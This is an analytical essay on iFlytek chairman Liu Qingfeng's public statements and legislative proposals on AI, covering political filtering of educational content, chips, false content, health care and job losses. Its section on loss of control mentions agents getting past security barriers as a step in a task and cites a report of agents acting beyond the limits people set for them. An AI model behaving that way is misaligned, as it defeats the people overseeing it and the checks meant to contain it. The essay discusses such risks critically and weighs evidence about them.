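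The case shows that "safe" content in China has to be politically acceptable as well as accurate, so a company could make a tablet less "safe" by making it more accurate. The Communist Party still officially venerates Mao, and the government censors criticism of past leaders. At the time, the government had also proposed a blacklist of sources that developers couldn't use to train AI models. Whether Mao was intolerant is a historical judgement, so a filter that removes the sentence calling him intolerant doesn't correct a factual error.

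In his 2026 statement, Liu said AI in schools must give accurate explanations, offer appropriate content and protect pupils' information. "Appropriate" presumably covers this political requirement as well as ordinary child protection. The episode also shows a limit of tracing, because iFlytek could identify the supplier and respond only after a family had found the essay.

### Liu's view of losing control

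In an interview with National Business Daily on 22 October 2026, Liu discussed loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. He said that nothing yet supports the fear of a "complete" loss of control. AI can imitate emotions, he said, but it has no real self-awareness, and no existing algorithm could support it. In his view, systems that seem to rewrite their own code are following human instructions in a restricted environment, and people set their limits.

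Liu was less sure about the future. He said it was hard to tell whether AI would develop self-awareness, or whether self-awareness might emerge as developers keep making models larger. The newspaper's headline, that readers needn't worry about loss of control for now, overstates his confidence.

Liu thought misuse was a nearer danger. If there were no limits on its applications, someone could use a very strong model to hack into systems or steal a bank's secrets. As a recent example of the skills involved, the newspaper reported that security researchers had used AI to confirm that attackers could exploit two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used on servers around the world. Liu considered AI's effect on jobs even more urgent.

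He is right to take misuse seriously, and the argument doesn't depend on any theory of machine consciousness. His reassurance about self-awareness is weaker. In the same interview, he said that training methods hadn't fundamentally changed in the past year and that the main changes were larger models and more and better data. Yet he also said that people probably hadn't expected AI to solve hundreds of mathematical research problems so quickly. If larger models can gain abilities that experts didn't foresee, the lack of a known algorithm for self-awareness is a poor guide to what later models will do.

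An AI system doesn't need self-awareness to escape control. In a commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI uses more and more of the world's materials, land and energy to make them, without any malice. The same reasoning applies to more ordinary tasks. If a security barrier blocks an agent that has a goal and enough tools, getting past the barrier can become another step in the task.

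Zhong also points out that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a sequence its designers never imagined. This complicates Liu's rule about confirming actions, because a person who approves each operation separately may see nothing wrong with any of them.

Liu's claim that people set the limits is easier to test than his claim about self-awareness. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had acted outside the limits people set for them. Setting limits therefore does not guarantee that an agent will stay within them.

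Liu could reply that he meant complete loss of control, and that a breach people can discover and stop falls well short of that. This is a fair defence of his wording, but he would be conceding that partial loss of control has already happened. The hacking skills he worries about people using are also the skills an agent would need to escape a restricted environment.

### Xi Jinping and Qiushi

President Xi Jinping had raised the subject three months before Liu's interview, when he opened WAIC in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and always under human control (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese wording, which Xinhua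 quoted, puts more stress on timing, saying that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures.

This was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI, Arcesati writes in the DigiChina forum. She isn't sure he meant what AI safety researchers call misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. But he distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean he was thinking of flaws in the models themselves. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind, and pay it more attention now that the models are approaching the frontier.

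Liu and Xi both want AI that people can trust and control, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Xi asked for better safeguards now, while Liu said that the worst fear had no present basis. Liu's People's Daily statement doesn't mention loss of control. The two positions are compatible, since a government can prepare for a danger before it arrives. Liu's rules on confirmation, review and tracing could be among the safeguards Xi asked for.

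Liu's views differ more from those in an essay by Qing Yuan, published in Qiushi on 16 November 2026. The journal's website published part of it eleven days later as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people didn't expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay also describes advanced agents as continually evolving, with limits that traditional assessments struggle to predict, whereas Liu had said less than a month earlier that people define those limits.

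The essay supports Liu on misuse, since Qing Yuan also reported that criminals had used AI in 2026 for automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities. The warning about human survival is a single sentence in a long essay, much of it about inequality between countries, fragmented international rules and export controls. Qing Yuan suggested that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan gave no evidence for the "signs", so the essay is better evidence of what the Party is willing to publish than of what the models can do.

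### What would settle the disagreement

Experts disagree widely about the danger. At WAIC in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI completely escaping control at 10 to 20 percent, according to Zhong's commentary on Qiushi's website. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people who expect AI to take over are largely projecting human behaviour onto machines. Liu's view of the present is closer to LeCun's, but he is less certain than LeCun about the future.

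More argument about self-awareness is unlikely to help, because there is no agreed test for it and a system could escape control without it. A more useful test would be what agents do when breaking a rule is the easiest way to finish a task. Liu's confidence in human limits will look justified if stronger models break rules less often and reliably stop when told to, while the warning in Qiushi will look more accurate if they break rules more often, hide it or keep working after an order to stop.

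Whether a breach counts against Liu's view also depends on its cause. It is consistent with his view if an engineer forgot to block the action, because people then failed to set the right limits, but it counts against him if the agent found a way around a correct block. Evidence from everyday use would be especially valuable, because an agent may behave differently in a test. iFlytek could provide some of this evidence for Spark by publishing how often its agents try to do something their rules forbid, and it should already have the records if it follows Liu's own rule on tracing.

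## How the speeches compare with his proposals to the legislature

Liu's seat in the NPC lets him ask the government for specific rules and money. Under China's law on deputies, a single deputy can submit a written suggestion, while a bill needs the support of at least 30 deputies or a whole delegation. The legislature's staff pass the suggestion to the responsible ministry or agency, which must reply but doesn't have to agree. It normally has three months to do so, or six if the subject is difficult.

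No official reply to Liu's AI proposals has come to light, so the only way to look for his influence is to compare his requests with later policy, which is weak evidence. A deputy might hope for a reply like the one the city of Changzhou gave in June 2026, after a local political adviser asked it to protect vulnerable workers from the effects of AI. The city's labour bureau answered that AI had created many jobs, and the city is exploring a system to assess AI's effects on employment, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site.

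### From teaching devices to domestic chips

Liu's earlier proposals were mostly about bringing AI into public services. In 2022 he submitted eight suggestions on education, health care and care for the elderly, according to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2022). He wanted schools to use more of the new teaching devices, and presented this as a way to carry out the government's "double reduction" policy on homework and private tutoring. Zhang (2022) reported that he also asked for standards for these devices and for more use of AI in managing chronic disease. iFlytek sells products for both teaching and chronic disease management.

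By March 2023 ChatGPT had changed his priorities. Ma (2023), in *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models*, reported Liu's view that there was still "a significant gap" between Chinese models and ChatGPT. He asked for faster development, with leading companies in charge of joint research with universities, and for wider use of the models in schools and medicine. Ten weeks later, with Spark newly released, he claimed in Tianjin that it already beat ChatGPT at several tasks. The two statements don't strictly conflict, but his emphasis shifted as he went from seeking state support to promoting a product.

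In 2024, Liu proposed a national plan for general AI, meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. According to Chinese press accounts, the plan covered computing, data, testing standards, research, training, law and ethics. In CGTN's *NPC Deputy Liu Qingfeng proposes creation of national AI development plan* (2024), he discussed how new investment could narrow the gap with the United States.

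The State Council, China's cabinet, published a broad AI policy in August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It covers the years to 2035 and supports research, data, computing and talent, so it overlaps with Liu's proposal. However, the government had already put "AI+" into its annual work report at the March 2024 session, the same session where Liu made his proposal. The policy also mainly aims to get almost every industry to adopt AI, whereas the title of Liu's proposal put the development of general AI first.

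According to *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025), Liu asked in March 2025 for special funding for companies that develop domestic AI chips and for companies that train large language models on them. He also wanted the government to encourage state-owned companies to give priority to models developed on domestic chips.

This proposal is far more specific than his speeches on self-reliance, and it makes iFlytek's interest much easier to see. Liu said that every publicly downloadable large language model except Spark had been trained on Nvidia's chips. If he was right, Spark was the only publicly downloadable model that state-owned companies could have favoured under his proposal.

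Later policy moved in the same direction. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. That measure applies to chips, while Liu had asked for a preference for domestic models. American export controls had also given Beijing a strong reason to act without his prompting.

### False content

Liu's other 2025 proposals dealt more with harm. In the one on hallucination, he argued that newer models can produce false text so detailed and coherent that readers struggle to recognise it as false. Such text can then spread online and enter the training data for the next models. According to Chinese press accounts, he mainly asked for a labelling system for trustworthy data and technology to detect hallucinated material and remove it regularly.

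The second request is much harder to carry out, because somebody has to decide that a text is false before removing it, while a label only has to record where the text came from. That decision may be simple for an invented drug dose, but it is harder for a judgement about history, such as the essay about Mao on a tablet that got iFlytek into trouble.

On 14 March 2025, three days after the legislature's session closed, China's internet regulator and three other bodies issued rules that require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The regulator had published a draft the previous September, so work on the rules began well before the session. Liu was also not the only one to raise the subject. The Cailianshe reporter Fu Jing counted nearly ten deputies and political advisers with suggestions on AI safety that March. They included Li Dongsheng of the electronics company TCL,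 who asked for penalties for services that fail to label AI content, and Lei Jun of Xiaomi, who wanted action against faked faces and voices.

The rules also address only part of Liu's concern, because an answer labelled as machine-generated can still be wrong.

### Insurance against losing a job to AI

The most original of the 2025 proposals was for unemployment insurance. Liu asked for a pilot programme with "a government-led, commercially operated model" (Sun, *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?*). A dedicated fund would protect the jobs most exposed to AI, and insurers would develop their own policies alongside it. Liu also asked for an early-warning system in the manufacturing regions of the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas, and for free training for people on low incomes. Companies that use AI on a large scale would have to report how many jobs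 it had displaced and how they planned to find new work for the people who had held them.

The main difficulty is deciding whose job AI has taken. Suppose a call centre installs a chatbot, loses a big client and dismisses half its staff. Liu's scheme would require someone to determine which event caused the dismissals, which ordinary unemployment insurance does not. The company reports could help settle such cases, although a company might blame AI to get its former workers a better payment, or blame the lost client to protect its reputation.

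Private insurers would also have trouble if many people lost their jobs at once, because the claims would all arrive together. This is a good reason for the government to lead the scheme, but it doesn't settle who should pay into the fund, in particular whether companies that sell AI, such as iFlytek, should contribute. Liu's proposed reporting duty would fall on companies that use AI, many of which are iFlytek's customers.

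### The 2026 proposals

Of the 2026 proposals Liu described to China Securities Journal during the session, those on health care were the most detailed (*AI将成为全民智能助手*, 2026). He asked for entry standards for AI "family doctors" and health assistants, including requirements for data security and accuracy. Regulators would keep checking the products after approval, and written rules would define where people could use them and who was responsible. He also wanted to add AI services to the basic public health system, which gives residents a package of state-funded care.

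These requests go further than the statement on trustworthy AI that he published in November, which let companies set the rules for their own products. Under the March proposal, the state would set the standard and could bar products that fail it. The rule would also bind iFlytek, but it could still help the company. iFlytek's medical assistant already works in hundreds of counties, so the company is better placed than a start-up to pass an entry test, and the same proposal would open a new source of public money to those that pass.

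Liu proposed a national programme for rare diseases in which AI companies, hospitals and drug makers would work together on diagnosis, treatment and drug trials. Pilot projects would then take the technology to local clinics, where doctors may never have seen such a disease.

Under Liu's education proposals, schools would teach the basics of AI, vocational colleges would offer practical courses in working with machines, universities would combine AI with other subjects, and the national online platform would provide courses for adults. He presented these changes as a response to AI's effect on jobs.

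He also wanted cheaper compliance, suitable tax rules, easier credit and subsidised computing for "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses AI to do the work of a staff. But six months later, at his recruiting talks in Beijing that September, he said that 99.9 percent of ventures in which one person uses a model to handle finance, research, sales and management would eventually fail, according to 张. He explained that a model can do 95 to 99 percent of the basic work, but complicated tasks break down unless a skilled professional checks the rest. A government might still subsidise such ventures in the hope that the rare success repays the cost, but a founder considering one of the easier loans would want to know the failure rate Liu gave the students.

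The March newspaper account does not mention a safety net proposal, but Liu told National Business Daily on 22 October 2026 that a basic safety net had been his "No. 1 proposal" at that year's session. His recollection is the only evidence for it. The newspaper may have left it out, or he may have been thinking of the insurance scheme he proposed in 2025, which is well documented. Asia Insurance Review's *Proposal for AI unemployment insurance gains momentum in China* (2025) confirms the date of that scheme.

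### The jobs forecast

Liu's argument in the October interview starts from his estimate that within perhaps five years, and ten at most, 10 to 20 percent of people could produce everything society now needs for production and daily life.

He concluded that society first needs a guaranteed minimum, because without one it will run into trouble. Next, it might cut the working week from five days to three and the working day from eight hours to four, so that more people could keep a job and a sense of achievement. Finally, it would have to recognise new kinds of work. He suggested that people might earn a wage for exercising every day or for singing well. He thought China might have the best chance in the world of managing the change because of how it governs society.

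If production needed only 10 to 20 percent of today's labour, Liu's shorter week would not be enough to keep everyone employed. Three four-hour days make 12 hours, or 30 percent of the 40-hour week he starts from, so only between a third and two thirds of today's workers would have jobs. The rest would have no work unless someone paid them for other activities, such as singing.

But it isn't clear whether he meant 10 to 20 percent of workers or of the whole population when he said "people". Only about half of China's population has a job now. If he meant the whole population, production would need roughly 20 to 40 percent of today's workers, and the 12-hour week could employ at least two thirds of today's workers and possibly all of them. The two outcomes are different enough that a policy suited to one might fail in the other.

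"What society needs" is just as unclear. If Liu meant only physical goods, the United States is already within his range, because farming, mining, construction and manufacturing employ only about 15 percent of its workers, though it also imports many goods. Most of its workers are in services. If he also meant services, including nursing, teaching and childcare, the forecast is extraordinary.

Liu cited no study for the figure, which he called his own estimate. He based it on the recent progress of AI, especially its combination with hardware. Some of his other remarks that year point to a slower change. In March he told China Securities Journal that robots still had to get better at understanding their surroundings and carrying out tasks, and factories and farms can't do without most of their workers until that happens. His remark about the last few percent of a complicated task also suggests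 a slower change, because if that part needs an expert, the number of experts limits how quickly companies can replace everyone else.

AI has repeatedly improved faster than experts expected, as he could fairly point out, but the forecast also depends on how companies respond. They have to buy the machines, reorganise their work around them and accept legal responsibility for the machines' mistakes, and ten years is a short time for a whole economy to do that.

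Other forecasts are far less dramatic. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, cited in China Daily's *AI impact to change future workforce* (2025), forecast that 92 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million new ones would appear. It relies heavily on an employer survey, covers causes besides AI and dates from January 2025, so it may well underestimate what current models can do. Still, its forecast would have to be off by a huge margin for Liu to be right.

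Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is closer to Liu in his concern. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), he warned that AI could create fewer jobs than it destroys, and that the new jobs could arrive after the old ones are gone. The delay alone could do great harm, because displaced workers need an income in the meantime. But he argued that law and policy can steer developers away from replacing workers, since cutting labour is only one way to raise productivity. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he also recommended reforms to welfare and to household registration, the system that ties many public benefits to a person's official home.

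Zhang Bin, a member of China's national political advisory body, put more faith in markets. In China Daily's *Market reforms key to tap AI job creation potential, says CPPCC member* (2026), he argued that reform could open new industries and jobs. Liu's forecast largely leaves out these new jobs because it estimates how many people could produce what society needs now. If people want more or different things as they become richer, some of the spare labour will go into providing them.

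The forecast is also hard to reconcile with his insurance scheme. Insurance works when many people pay in and a few claim. If only one or two people in ten had to work, the payments would need to come mainly from taxes on the machines' output or from a share in their ownership. Similarly, a 12-hour week would help workers only if their pay didn't fall with their hours. Liu's insurance makes sense for a difficult transition, but he hasn't explained how to finance the society he says may follow it.

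### The State Council's opinion on jobs

On 23 October 2026, the day after Liu's interview, the government announced an opinion on AI and employment from the State Council's General Office. Such an opinion is an instruction to ministries and local governments but isn't a law. According to 新华网, its 18 tasks include training, support for people changing jobs, better social security for gig workers, and a system for assessing the risk to employment before AI spreads. Officials are also to monitor and give early warning of job losses, and adapt the distribution of income to AI. National Business Daily quoted an instruction to control the scope and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries to limit the shock to workers.

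Several of these tasks resemble what Liu requested in 2025, particularly early warning and training. The announced tasks don't include the special insurance, company reports or shorter working week he proposed. The government's approach to the working week is almost the opposite of his, since it wants to create jobs and slow their replacement, while he is preparing for most jobs to disappear.

The interview can't have influenced a document that the government had already written. His 2025 proposal could have, but the opinion has a long official history of its own:

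- In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for better assessment of how new technology affects employment.
- In January 2026 the labour ministry said it would issue documents on AI and jobs, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*.
- On 7 March the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, held a news conference at which the government said it was studying measures, as reported in China Daily's *Highlights of news conference on people's livelihood* (2026).
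- The new five-year plan already contained the phrase about strengthening AI's "job-creation effect", which Economic Daily quoted in July and which heads the first group of tasks in the opinion.

On one point, another deputy, Ma Yide, came closer to the opinion than Liu did. China Policy reported that Ma asked in 2026 for a system to assess AI's impact on employment, and the opinion provides for one. His request also came after the Central Committee's, so it too may have followed official thinking.

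On 3 November the national planning agency promised to monitor the risk of AI replacing workers and to provide "safety-net" (*doudi*) social security, according to Cailianshe. Liu had used the same word twelve days earlier, but it is a standard term in Chinese welfare policy. At most, Liu was one of several people who pressed the government on an issue it had already decided to address.

### Promotion and regulation

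Liu's record only partly fits the expectation that he would promote AI at the forums and call for regulating it in the legislature.

| Theme | Speeches, statements and interviews | Proposals to the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computing | Company festival, Beijing, October 2026: Spark proves that training on Chinese chips works | 2025: funding, and priority in purchases by state-owned companies |
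| False content | State-hosted congress, Tianjin, May 2023: large models can get facts wrong | 2025: labels for trustworthy data; detection and removal of false content |
| Jobs | Newspaper interview, Beijing, October 2026: safety net, shorter week, new kinds of paid work | 2025: insurance, early warning, company reports. 2026: AI education; a safety net, by Liu's account |
| Education and health | Newspaper statement, November 2026: accurate teaching; doctors make the final judgement | 2022: teaching devices, chronic disease. 2026: entry standards and a place in public health care; AI courses |
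| Loss of control | Newspaper interview, Beijing, October 2026: no present basis for fearing a complete loss | None known |

The proposals contain nearly all of Liu's requests for binding rules, but also his most direct requests for public money and public-sector customers, so they promote AI at least as much as the speeches do. The speeches also include some frank admissions, such as his remark in Tianjin about factual errors.

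His statements about jobs vary more clearly with the occasion. On 22 October 2026 he gave both the festival speech and the newspaper interview. Coverage of the festival, such as 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026), is about the new model and related products. In the interview, he said that most people's work might soon be unnecessary and asked how they would then make a living. Eleven days later, in the statement carried by People's Daily, he wrote that AI would free people from heavy and repetitive labour and let more of them share in the benefits. He didn't mention unemployment or ask how people would make a living.

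Loss of control is the only theme in the table on which he has no known proposal. Given his worry about misuse, he could propose requiring companies to test very strong models before release or to report serious incidents, and either rule would apply to his own company's model, Spark.
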